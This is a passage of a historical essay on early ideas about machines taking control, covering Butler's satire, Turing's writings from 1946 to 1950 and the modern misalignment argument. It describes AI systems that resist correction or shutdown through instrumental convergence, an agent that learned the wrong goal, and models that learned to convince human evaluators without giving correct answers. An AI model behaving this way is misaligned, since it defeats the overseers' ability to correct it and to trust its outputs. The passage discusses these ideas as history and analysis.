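# Early warnings of machines taking control in the writings of Alan Turing and John McCarthy

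## Background: the misalignment argument and Samuel Butler's machines

Alan Turing and John McCarthy helped to found the study of artificial intelligence, and both wrote about what might follow if it succeeded. The sentence that people now quote most often comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk from around 1951 for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Turing asked listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were possible, and concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

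Writers on AI risk treat this as an early statement of their concern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, quotes it in its section on misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names Turing, along with the mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, among the founders of computing who raised the possibility of losing control.

It is less clear what kind of claim the sentence makes. Turing stated an assumption before it, so it is at most a conditional forecast. He gives no reason in it to think the machines would want anything bad, and he ends it by referring listeners to Samuel Butler's comic novel *Erewhon* (1872), so it can be heard as a joke. Whether Turing was warning about misaligned AI therefore depends on what "misaligned" adds to "in control", and partly on what Butler had written.

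### The argument in five steps

A machine is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define the term similarly and point out that alignment is always to somebody, so a system that does what its developer intends may refuse what its user asks. The argument that misaligned machines endanger people has five steps.

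1. *Possibility*: machines can match human intelligence.
2. *Overtaking*: they go on to exceed it, perhaps fast.
3. *Loss of control*: people can no longer correct the machines or stop them.
4. *Wrong aims*: what the machines pursue differs from what people intended.
5. *Remedy*: something can be done about this, or nothing can.

Published versions divide the argument differently. The philosopher Leonard Dung's version, which Uuk and colleagues summarise, has four premises: systems able to disempower humanity are feasible by 2100; somebody will build them, because the various actors cannot coordinate on holding back; some will be misaligned, because aligning advanced models is very hard; and the misaligned ones will try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with almost any objective. The five steps omit the second premise and assume, as Turing did in his talk, that the machines will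 be built.

When machines overtake people, people lose control because they can no longer oversee the machines. Developers have relied on human evaluators to spot a model's bad behaviour and penalise it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this safeguard fails once systems become too capable for people to notice the bad behaviour, or even to understand it.

Wrong aims matter to control for a different reason. A machine that is switched off achieves nothing, so a machine with almost any goal does better at it by staying on, and usually by having more resources and less interference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. A wrong aim would otherwise be an ordinary defect that someone would notice and fix, but instrumental convergence gives a sufficiently capable machine a reason to prevent the fix. Loss of control still doesn't necessarily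 follow. Uuk and colleagues note that safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control, though it is disputed whether any measures would be enough for a very capable one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small experiment that illustrates the fourth step, which is the easiest to overlook. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It could still navigate well, but it had learned to pursue a location, although the researchers had meant it to pursue the coin.

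Nobody needs to fear the coin agent. A modern chess program is better at chess than any human player, and it does what its makers wanted, which is to win games. If cleverness alone made machines dangerous, the chess program would be the one to worry about. The misalignment argument is about what happens when a machine has the coin agent's kind of fault and the chess program's advantage over people, and acts in the world rather than on a board.

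(Training can also go wrong through the reward itself. In another experiment in the same report, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, and no better at producing correct answers.)

Some people argue for the danger without the fourth step. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, counts 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, in which a superintelligence harms humanity because its goals are misaligned. It counts another 6, from 4 speakers, that rest on the gap in intelligence alone. In this second argument, a vastly cleverer entity can predict and exploit people, who can neither control it nor bargain with it. The argument seems incomplete because it establishes that people would be at the machine's mercy but still needs a premise about what the machine would do with them, just as how horses and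 dogs fare depends a great deal on their owners.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some try to get the machine's aims right in training. Others assume this may fail, and work on monitoring the machine and restricting what it can access. A third option is not to build the machine. Some experts reject the argument itself, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of models available up to mid-2025 and called loss of control "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of losing control, and AI has advanced a good deal since those models.

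### "Darwin among the Machines"

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was an Englishman who went to New Zealand in 1859 and farmed sheep. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, he got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

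Butler begins the letter by noting that machinery had quickly advanced from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had hardly changed. He then argues that usefulness to people determines which machines survive, much as natural selection does for animals. People keep the machines that serve them best and go on improving them, partly by adding more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler says will be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He predicts that, given enough time, people will find themselves "the inferior race".

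Butler expects a surprisingly comfortable life for people under the machines. Man will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. The machines will need people to feed them, mend them and build their successors, so they will have good reason to treat people kindly, and people may well be better off "under the beneficent rule of the machines" than they are in their wild state. Butler sees a weakness in this argument, which is that the machines will depend on people only until they can reproduce by themselves, and people are already working to make that possible. He remarks that the day seems very remote, and does not say whether the machines would still be kind after it came.

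In Butler's letter, the machines therefore gain control without a revolt. Each day a few more people spend their lives tending machines, and it is just a question of time before the machines hold "real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". The letter then changes tone and calls for "war to the death", urging people to destroy every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, Butler replies that the objection proves the servitude has already begun.

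By that reply, people are in control only if they could still stop using machines, so they can lose control without any machine having planned it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reaches a similar position by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It infers that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which a system works to undermine human oversight, from "passive" loss of control, which comes about through over-reliance and describes almost all of Butler's story.

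### "The Book of the Machines"

Nine years later Butler included a much longer version in *Erewhon*. The narrator finds a hidden country whose people once had advanced machinery but destroyed it after a learned professor convinced them that machines would supplant mankind. They spared only machinery that had been in use for more than 271 years. Three chapters, titled *The Book of the Machines*, are presented as a translation of the professor's treatise.

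The treatise does more than the 1863 letter to show that conscious machines are possible. The professor writes that anyone who had seen the Earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have sworn that consciousness could never come out of it, yet it did. He concludes that the lack of consciousness in present machines is no assurance that future ones will lack it. If actions that people call mechanical, like a plant closing on a fly, contain some consciousness, he argues, then the higher machines may have the germs of it too. If they contain none, then humans descended from things with no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way.

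He fears that machines will overtake humans because they are changing so fast, and he expects no comparable advance in human powers to offset this. He writes, "I fear none of the existing machines", and admits that the more advanced ones already in use are harmless in themselves. He would still destroy them, because he thinks people should check the machines' progress while they still can.

The account of dependence in *Erewhon* is darker than in the 1863 letter, with humans now more like the host of a parasite than happy cattle. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of the idea of evolving machines, read the book as describing humans and machines that evolve together, driven by market economics. Machines already make most other machines, and people put enormous labour into making them "breed" better because they believe it serves their interests. In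 the treatise's words, the machines have preyed upon "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". The professor also worries that machines will even out human strength so much that the body degenerates.

One sentence comes close to the fourth step. The professor concedes that some people may say man's moral influence will be enough to rule the machines, but he doubts that it will ever be safe to put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine". He doesn't develop the point, and it concerns a machine's character, whereas misalignment is a gap between the aim somebody meant to give a machine and the aim it pursues. Butler's texts contain hardly any such gap. His steam engines pump and haul as their owners wish, and each one is a good bargain. People lose their position through the combined effect of these bargains, without any machine having to disobey.

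### How much of this is satire

In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, some six weeks after *Erewhon* appeared, Butler called the machine takeover an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first developed it for fun, "without a particle of serious meaning", and had put it into the novel to show "how easy it is to be plausible" with a little ingenuity and distortion. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler (no relation), which argues by analogy from the order of nature to the divine government that the Bible describes. The satire suggests that if an analogy can establish that conclusion, another can establish that steam engines will inherit the Earth.

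The letter is not fully reliable evidence, because Butler was apologising to Darwin, whom he revered, for seeming to mock him. But he could have denied mocking Darwin without calling his own theory absurd. He also repeated the point in public. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and declined to name the book he was aiming at. The texts themselves also contain plenty of evidence that he did not mean the theory seriously. In the 1863 letter he looks forward to courtship between steam engines, and the professor's treatise includes a speech by a potato.

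Still, Butler seems to have been seriously interested in the relation between people and machines, even if he meant the takeover as a joke. He rewrote the piece at least twice in under ten years. In an 1865 article he tried out the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs of the human body and improve the people who use them. That view led him to a theory of evolution that he still called "quite sound" in 1901.

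Later readers have sometimes missed the satire in Butler's 1863 letter. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), put the letter first in a timeline of ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk and presented it as a sincere worry. Taking the letter seriously has some merit, because its points about speed and dependence should be judged on their merits even if Butler didn't believe them. The satire also complicates Turing's citation of *Erewhon*, which does not prove that he feared machines, and historians still disagree about how much irony Turing intended.

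### Turing, McCarthy and the stored program

Butler's machines improved only when people built better ones. Turing and McCarthy were thinking about a machine that could alter its own instructions.

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician. In a 1936–37 paper he described a universal machine, a single device that can do the work of any other computing machine when given a description of that machine. He spent the war breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, joined the National Physical Laboratory in 1945 to design an electronic computer, and moved to the University of Manchester in 1948. Muggleton (2012), in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, calls Turing's 1950 article in *Mind* the first major academic paper on the foundations of artificial intelligence.

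In that article, *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950), Turing divides a digital computer into a store, an executive unit that carries out individual operations, and a control that keeps them in the right order. In a stored-program computer, the store holds both instructions and data as numbers. This means one instruction can change another. For example, if an instruction means "add the number in cell 20 to the total", a second instruction can add 1 to it, so that it then means "add the number in cell 21". Early programmers used this trick to work down a list, but in principle a program can rewrite any part of itself, including in response to what has happened to it so far. A stored-program computer first ran a program at Manchester in June 1948.

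John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician who earned a doctorate at Princeton in 1951. With Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, he wrote the 1955 proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. The project took place in 1956 and gave artificial intelligence its name. In 1958 he designed Lisp, a programming language in which programs have the same form as the data they work on, so one program can easily build or change another. He moved to Stanford University in 1962 and founded its artificial intelligence laboratory. While there, in the 1970s, he considered in letters and memoranda whether people could lose control of intelligent machines.

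## Turing from 1946 to 1950: machines that learn, and the people who objected

### The "electronic brain" of 1946

Nobody had built a stored-program computer by the autumn of 1946, but people were already arguing in British newspapers about whether one would think. Lord Mountbatten, the wartime commander, started the argument on 31 October in his presidential address to the British Institution of Radio Engineers. He spoke of an "electronic brain", machines that would play chess and a revolution of the mind, and The Times reported the speech the next day. His information came from the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing was designing the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE.

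Two senior scientists wrote to The Times to calm the discussion. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, objected on 7 November to the word "brain", because computing machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Sir Charles Darwin, the laboratory's director and a grandson of the naturalist, backed him a few days later. Darwin wrote that a great part of the human brain is an unconscious automatic machine, and that engineers could hope to imitate only this part. He expected the new machines to increase the need for thought rather than replace it.

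Hartree's claim has two meanings, and Turing spent much of the next four years distinguishing them. It can mean that a computer follows its program, which is true of any working computer, or that its programmers know what it will do, which is false for many programs. Only the second meaning is reassuring, because you needn't worry much about losing control of a machine if you know in advance everything it will do.

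Turing gave his own view in a private letter to W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who studied how machines and nervous systems regulate themselves. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, dates the letter to about 19 November 1946, within a week of Darwin's appearing in print. Copeland (2004) prints most of it in *The Essential Turing*, an annotated edition of Turing's main writings. Turing told Ashby that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in practical computing. He expected people to use the ACE at first in "an entirely disciplined manner", but thought a machine used this way would be "entirely uncritical when anything goes wrong" and would lack originality.

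But nothing in the ACE's construction required anyone to use it that way. Turing hoped to make it try out variations in its behaviour and accept or reject them. A brain may learn by growing new connections between its cells, and he pointed out that a computer could imitate this without rewiring, because only the data in its memory would have to change.

### The 1947 lecture: slaves, pupils and masters

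On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society. Copeland knows of no earlier public lecture that mentions computer intelligence. Much of Turing's lecture is about engineering, and one of the routines he describes shows how modest the first self-altering programs were.

The routine finds 1/*a* for a given number *a*. The machine starts with a guess *u* and repeatedly replaces it with *u* + *u*(1 − *au*). If *a* is 5 and the first guess is 0.1, the next guesses are 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, which approach the answer, 0.2. The quantity 1 − *au* measures the error, and each step squares it, so it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0039. To end the loop, Turing had the machine calculate a number that is 0 while the error is large and 1 once the error is tiny, and then add this number to one of its own instructions. The instruction sends the machine round again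 until adding 1 turns it into a different instruction, which takes the machine out of the loop. Turing compared this to an aeroplane circling an aerodrome and asking permission to land after each circle.

The programmer has planned that alteration, so Hartree's claim still holds in both senses. Turing granted that people intended at first to treat the machines "as slaves", giving them only jobs that the user fully understands, but he asked whether they must always do so. He imagined a machine whose initial instructions could modify themselves when there was good reason. After it had run for some time, its instructions might have changed out of all recognition while it still did very worthwhile calculations. Its makers would not have foreseen its progress. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who has learnt much from his master but added much more by his own work, and he felt obliged to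 call this intelligence.

Turing says in this passage that the altered machine might "possibly" still be getting results of the type people wanted when they set it up, only more efficiently. The word "possibly" matters for the later argument because it allows that the machine may have drifted to results of some other type. A modern writer on AI risk would probably worry about that case. Turing required only that people would have to admit the calculations were worthwhile, so he seems to have assumed that people would continue to judge the machine's work.

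Turing came nearer to the idea that a machine might have the wrong aims in a remark about programming languages. A computer, he said, interprets whatever people tell it "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion", and trouble is bound to follow unless one "says exactly what one means". The remark describes a gap between what someone intends and what the machine does. But Turing was explaining to mathematicians why they would need exact notation, and the trouble he had in mind was presumably a wrong answer or wasted time. He did not connect the remark with the self-altering machine he described a few minutes later.

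The lecture does warn of a danger, but it comes from people. Turing divided those who would work with the ACE into masters, who write its programs, and servants, who feed it cards and repair it. He expected the machine to take over from both. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters could be replaced because, once a technique becomes stereotyped, somebody can write a program to carry it out. They might refuse to let this happen and surround their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made dangerous suggestions. Turing called this "a very real danger". Some historians read the passage as an attack on intellectuals. Turing was worried here that a few people would keep control they ought to give up, which is the opposite of the harmful loss of control in the third step of the misalignment argument.

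In 1947 Turing asked for "fair play" for machines, and did not predict that they would overtake people in general. Mathematicians had proved that any machine that never gives a wrong answer must fail to solve certain problems, and critics concluded that machines could not be intelligent. Turing replied that human mathematicians make mistakes too, so nobody should demand infallibility from a machine. He said nobody should demand great originality either, since no man adds very much to the body of knowledge. He also wanted the machine to have contact with people so that it could "adapt itself to their standards", and thought chess might suit because an opponent's moves provide that contact automatically. He proposed this to make machines intelligent, but having a machine learn people's standards from people is also one of the remedies that alignment researchers later pursued.

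### "Intelligent Machinery", 1948

Work on building the ACE went slowly, and in the autumn of 1947 Turing left for a sabbatical year at Cambridge. In July, Darwin had explained that the laboratory had so far planned the machine to do work equivalent to that of the lower parts of the brain, and that Turing wanted to use the leave to see how much of the work of the higher parts a machine could do, for instance whether it could learn by experience. Darwin was evidently willing to fund this, although in November 1946 he had told readers of The Times that nobody could aspire to imitate the higher parts.

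Turing wrote up the results in the summer of 1948, after he had resigned and accepted a post at Manchester. Darwin called the report, *Intelligent Machinery*, a "schoolboy's essay" and thought it unsuitable for publication. It first appeared in print in 1968. Copeland calls it the first manifesto of artificial intelligence, which fairly describes its contents, but very few people can have read it in its first twenty years.

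Turing began with five reasons why people assume that machines cannot be intelligent. The first two are the ones that bear on danger.

- Objection (a) is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Turing says that intellectual people feel this as much as others, since "they have more to lose". He compares the prospect with that of another animal species superseding us, which he considers almost as disagreeable and indisputably possible in theory.
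- Objection (b) is a religious belief that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after the Greek myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods.

The other three are that past machines could do only simple and repetitive jobs, that mathematical theorems limit what machines can prove, and that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects its creator's. Turing argued against all three. He replied to the last that a teacher doesn't get the credit for his pupil's discoveries. The teacher expects to foresee what the pupil may do only in broad outline. Turing had already felt something like this when playing against simple chess programs worked out on paper.

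Turing declined to argue against (a) and (b). He wrote that they were "purely emotional" and did not really need refuting, though building the machines would probably have some effect on people who held them. But he conceded that, in so far as such arguments influence us, we are bound to feel "rather uneasy about the whole project, at any rate for the present". He also conceded that nobody could wholly ignore them, because the idea of intelligence is itself emotional. In stating objection (a), he had remarked that those who admit the possibility of a rival "all agree that its realization would be very disagreeable". Turing admitted the possibility, so he presumably agreed.

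He never explained why it would be disagreeable. The comparison with another species suggests loss of rank, and perhaps something worse, since species that supersede others usually harm them. But the rival machine in the report has no aims of its own that anyone should fear. It is only better at thinking, so at this point the report includes the second step of the argument, as a possibility, but no part of the fourth.

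Elsewhere in the report Turing does mention physical danger. He suggested that one way to build a thinking machine would be to take a whole man and replace every part of him with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels. To find things out for itself the machine would have to roam the countryside, "and the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". The tone is comic, and the danger seems to be that of a large, clumsy object on the loose. Turing dropped the plan because it was too slow and impracticable. He preferred to build a brain more or less without a body, and considered games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as fields for it to work in. He favoured those that needed little contact with the outside world because they made the machine easier to build, though a safety engineer might choose them for the same feature.

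### Training a P-type machine by hand

The report also describes an experiment in teaching a machine. Turing suggested that a human infant's cortex is largely unorganised and that training organises it. Much of that training works by reward and punishment, so he designed a machine, the P-type, to learn from two signals he called pleasure and pain. He ran it with pencil and paper.

At any moment the machine is in one of *N* numbered situations. Each situation may have a visible act, such as printing a letter. Training changes which situation the machine moves to next, but not the act that goes with each situation. From situation *s*, the machine moves to the situation whose number is the remainder when either 2*s* or 2*s* + 1 is divided by *N*. It uses 2*s* if the relevant entry in its table is 0, and 2*s* + 1 if the entry is 1. The entries start blank.

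When the machine reaches a blank entry, it picks 0 or 1 at random and writes the choice in tentatively. A pain signal wipes out every tentative entry. A pleasure signal makes every tentative entry permanent. Turing suggested pencil for the tentative entries and ink for the permanent ones. (In his full version, some entries depend instead on memory units, or on "sense lines" through which the teacher can pass information without rewarding or punishing.)

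A machine with three situations is enough to show the process. A remainder of 0 counts as situation 3.

| Situation | Visible act | Next situation if the entry is 0 | Next situation if the entry is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prints A | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | prints B | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | prints C | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the teacher wants the machine to print A, B, A, B and so on, and can see only the letters. The machine starts in situation 1, and coin tosses supply the random choices. At each moment, the machine prints a letter, the teacher may send a signal, and the machine then looks up its entry and moves.

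| Moment | Situation and act | Teacher's signal | Entry the machine then uses | Moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, prints A | none | blank; coin gives 1, in pencil | 3 |
| 2 | 3, prints C | pain: entry for 1 becomes blank | blank; coin gives 1, in pencil | 1 |
| 3 | 1, prints A | none | blank; coin gives 0, in pencil | 2 |
| 4 | 2, prints B | pleasure: entries for 1 and 3 go into ink | blank; coin gives 1, in pencil | 2 |
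| 5 | 2, prints B | pain: entry for 2 becomes blank | blank; coin gives 0, in pencil | 1 |
| 6 | 1, prints A | pleasure: entry for 2 goes into ink | 0, in ink | 2 |

All three table entries are now permanent, so the machine prints A and B alternately forever. The teacher has trained it to do what he wanted without knowing that it had a table.

If the teacher is slow at moment 4 and the pleasure signal arrives just after the coin has given 1 for situation 2, the signal puts that entry into ink along with the others. From then on the machine prints B endlessly, and no amount of pain will stop it, because pain in the P-type machine erases only pencil. The teacher meant to reward going from A to B, but the rule makes permanent whatever is in pencil when the reward comes, so it can fix a habit that nobody intended. This toy version of the fourth step follows from Turing's rules, although he did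 not draw it out. He did notice that the machine could get stuck in a ring of irrelevant situations, a related problem, and recommended giving pain for irrelevant choices as well as wrong ones to prevent it. In his own five-situation example, the machine soon fell into printing BABAB until a pain signal broke the cycle.

Turing then tried to train a P-type machine into a universal machine, able to carry out any program, which was much harder. He gave it an external memory and succeeded, on paper, but he admitted that the technique was "perhaps a little disappointing" because it wasn't much like teaching a child. He trained the machine only after finding out exactly what was inside it. First he let it run for a long time under continuous pain while he varied what came in on the sense lines, and he watched some thousands of moments of its behaviour until he could reconstruct its table. Next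 he worked out which entries would turn it into the machine he wanted. Finally, he used pleasure and pain to push each entry to the value he had chosen.

Turing hoped to do better once electronic computers were available. He would program a teaching policy into the computer, let the whole system run for a while, and then break in "as a kind of 'inspector of schools'" to see what progress it had made.

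Turing thought an intelligent machine needed both discipline, which lets people communicate with it, and initiative, which he defined only as whatever else intelligence requires. An adult with discipline alone, whose brain had become a pure universal machine, would have no common sense and "would obey the most ridiculous orders unflinchingly". One way to supply initiative was to let a disciplined machine make more and more of its own choices, until its behaviour followed from a small number of general principles. Once these were general enough, the machine would have "grown up" and people would no longer need to interfere.

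Turing saw the end of interference as the successful completion of the machine's upbringing. It is also the third step in the misalignment argument, and whether it is a disaster depends on whether the general principles are right. A parent who lets a grown child leave home similarly relies on the child having the right principles. Turing gave no test for whether a machine was ready, and he did not consider a machine that resisted interference before it had grown up.

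### Jefferson and the sonnet, 1949

The next public dispute began on 9 June 1949, when Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, gave a lecture in London called *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He said he would not accept a machine as the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by putting symbols together at random, and also know that it had written it. The Times reported the lecture under the headline "No Mind for Mechanical Man", and its reporter asked Turing for a reply.

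Turing's answer appeared on 11 June. He said the machine so far was "only a foretaste of what is to come", and he saw no reason why it could not enter any field normally covered by the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not exclude writing sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better than a person would. He added the university was interested in investigating the possibilities of machines for their own sake.

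"Equal terms" is a claim about possibility. In the remark about the sonnet, Turing goes slightly further and imagines machines with tastes that people do not share. The remark is weak evidence of his views, because it reads like a joke made to a reporter, and the *British Medical Journal*, which printed Jefferson's lecture two weeks later, commented that he had probably not meant it to be taken too seriously. But it is at least an example of machines valuing something other than what people value, and it is clearer than any in Turing's earlier texts.

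Turing's opponents were the ones who talked about danger. Jefferson thought the *idea* of thinking machines was dangerous, because it lent itself to "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and eroded the religious beliefs that supported good conduct. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey who wanted Turing's work to stop, wrote to The Times in June 1949 urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from it. He suggested that even materialists would feel obliged to guard themselves against the possible hostility of the machines, as the people of Butler's *Erewhon* had done. It's hard to say how literally he meant this, and he was more concerned about rulers who might come to share Turing's opinion of human beings.

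Jefferson's main point was about consciousness, but the misalignment argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious. The coin-collecting agent described earlier presumably felt nothing about coins, and it still went to the wrong place. Even if Jefferson was right that a machine would never feel pleasure at its successes, people might still lose control of one that was good enough at achieving its goals. Neither he nor Turing raised this point. They disagreed about whether machines could think, and each seems to have supposed that everything important depended on the answer.

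The argument continued at two sessions of a seminar on mind and machine in Manchester's philosophy department, in October and December 1949. Gonçalves thinks the opposition Turing met that year led him to devise the Turing test.

### The 1950 paper: a forecast and a refusal

In October 1950, in the philosophy journal *Mind*, Turing proposed a test, the "imitation game", to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen machine and an unseen person, and tries to work out which is which. Turing had already tried a version with chess moves instead of conversation, and described it in the 1948 report. He expected that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about a thousand million binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly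 after five minutes. He also believed that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Gonçalves argues that Turing intended the game as a thought experiment, and that the forecast describes a change he expected in how people would talk about machines. He points out that Turing kept varying the game's conditions and never fixed details such as the number of interrogators. That seems right about the game as Turing first presents it, although Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. On either reading, the forecast is about a first step. A machine that passes for a person three times in ten has not overtaken people, and the paper's last page only expresses the hope that machines will "eventually compete with men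 in all purely intellectual fields".

The emotional objection of 1948 returns under a new name. Turing calls it the "Heads in the Sand" objection and states it in two sentences: the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that they cannot do so. He says that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of us who think about the matter. We like to believe that man is superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that he is *necessarily* superior, since then he is in no danger of "losing his commanding position". Turing does not think the argument substantial enough to need refuting. He recommends consolation instead, and suggests looking for it in the transmigration of souls. (Presumably one might hope to come back as a machine.)

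Turing was right to dismiss this as an argument that machines cannot think, because dreadful consequences do not make a thing impossible. But the objection also claims that the consequences would be dreadful, and Turing did not address that claim. Somebody who thinks the machines are possible can accept it and conclude, for example, that people should build them carefully or not at all. This is roughly the modern argument, and Turing was well placed to make it, because he believed in the possibility more firmly than almost anyone. In *Mind* he neither made it nor answered it. His reply shows that he had noticed the fear of losing command and thought it a poor reason for disbelief, but it does not show whether he shared the fear.

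Ada Lovelace, writing in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had said that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to do. Hartree quoted her in a 1949 book. He had softened his 1946 position by then, and added that it might still be possible to build equipment that would "think for itself". Turing thoroughly agreed with him about this. His own reply to Lovelace was that machines took him by surprise very often, because he rarely calculated enough to know what to expect. He was again attacking the reassuring idea that whoever writes the instructions must know everything that follows from them.

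Turing returned to Lovelace with a comparison from nuclear physics. In an atomic pile, an early kind of reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. If the pile is below the critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. Above that size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were sub-critical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion were super-critical and might turn a single idea into a whole theory. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

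Near the threshold, a fairly small difference in the mind determines whether the number of ideas it produces is limited. If each idea leads on average to 0.8 further ideas, one idea from outside produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which adds up to 5 ideas. If each leads to 1.2, the total grows without limit, with about 38 ideas in the twentieth generation alone and about 1,470 in the fortieth.

Turing's comparison with the pile resembles what I. J. Good later called an intelligence explosion in its runaway growth, but differs in what grows. In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply while the mind that has them stays the same, whereas in Good's argument machines design better machines, so the capacity to produce improvements also grows. Turing separately foresaw machines that modify their own programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively", and he called these possibilities of the near future,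 but he did not connect them to the pile. He also warned readers not to rely on the comparison, which he classed among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments. He gave the pile's destruction no counterpart in the machine or in the people near it, so it seems to be only a fact about piles.

### The child machine and its teacher

Turing estimated how long it would take to program an adult mind directly. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate for fifty years might do it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". They would produce about 1.1 billion digits, which matches his estimate of the storage needed. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

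Turing thought nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change to correct it.

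By 1950 Turing had also seen that rewards and punishments convey little information. If the teacher cannot communicate in any other way, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of *Casabianca*, a poem English schoolchildren learned by heart, by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". The machine therefore also needed "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give it orders in some language.

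One version of the child machine would have a system of logic built in. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records as an established fact that the teacher said this. It also holds as a fact that everything the teacher says is true. From the two it concludes "Do your homework now", and it is built to carry out any command that becomes an established fact. Prohibitions could work in the same way, as "Do not go too near the edge" keeps a child from falling over an unfenced cliff. This is the nearest thing to a control mechanism in any of Turing's texts from these years. Because the machine would do as the teacher says, the 1947 warning about saying exactly what one means would apply to every word the teacher used.

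Turing also explains why a learning machine should have a random element. He describes learning as a search for "a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher" or meet some other standard. Since there are probably a great many satisfactory solutions, picking at random should work better than trying possibilities in order.

Both halves of this are still true of machine learning, and together they come very close to the fourth step. Behaviour can satisfy the teacher without being what he wants. If many forms of behaviour would satisfy him, the search may stop at one that matches his wishes only in the cases he has checked. The coin agent satisfied its trainers only while the coin stayed in the same place. Turing had what he needed to see this problem, but he used it to argue for random search, because he was trying to find *any* form of behaviour that would do. Having too many probably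 didn't worry him in 1950.

Turing also expected that the person teaching a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. This would apply most strongly to the later stages of the machine's education. It differs from ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Studying the machine's replies from outside might not help the teacher much either. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

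In 1948, Turing trained his P-type machine only after reconstructing its entire table. By 1950, he accepted that teachers would work without the table, which the field of interpretability now tries to recover. Turing welcomed this ignorance because it refuted the claim that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. People would be giving orders to a machine they did not understand and getting intelligent behaviour back.

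Turing mentions correcting a machine that has learned the wrong thing only in passing, while explaining why a machine that learns will sometimes make mistakes as people do. Learnt processes never produce a completely certain result, he says, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". He evidently assumed that a machine could unlearn things, and that a teacher would still be in a position to make it do so.

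## Turing in 1951 and 1952: the talks on machines taking control

In 1951 Turing gave two talks that end by considering what would follow if a machine became cleverer than the people who taught it. He wrote both for a general audience, and both are mostly about whether machines can think. The passages on danger total about 400 words, short enough to go through almost sentence by sentence.

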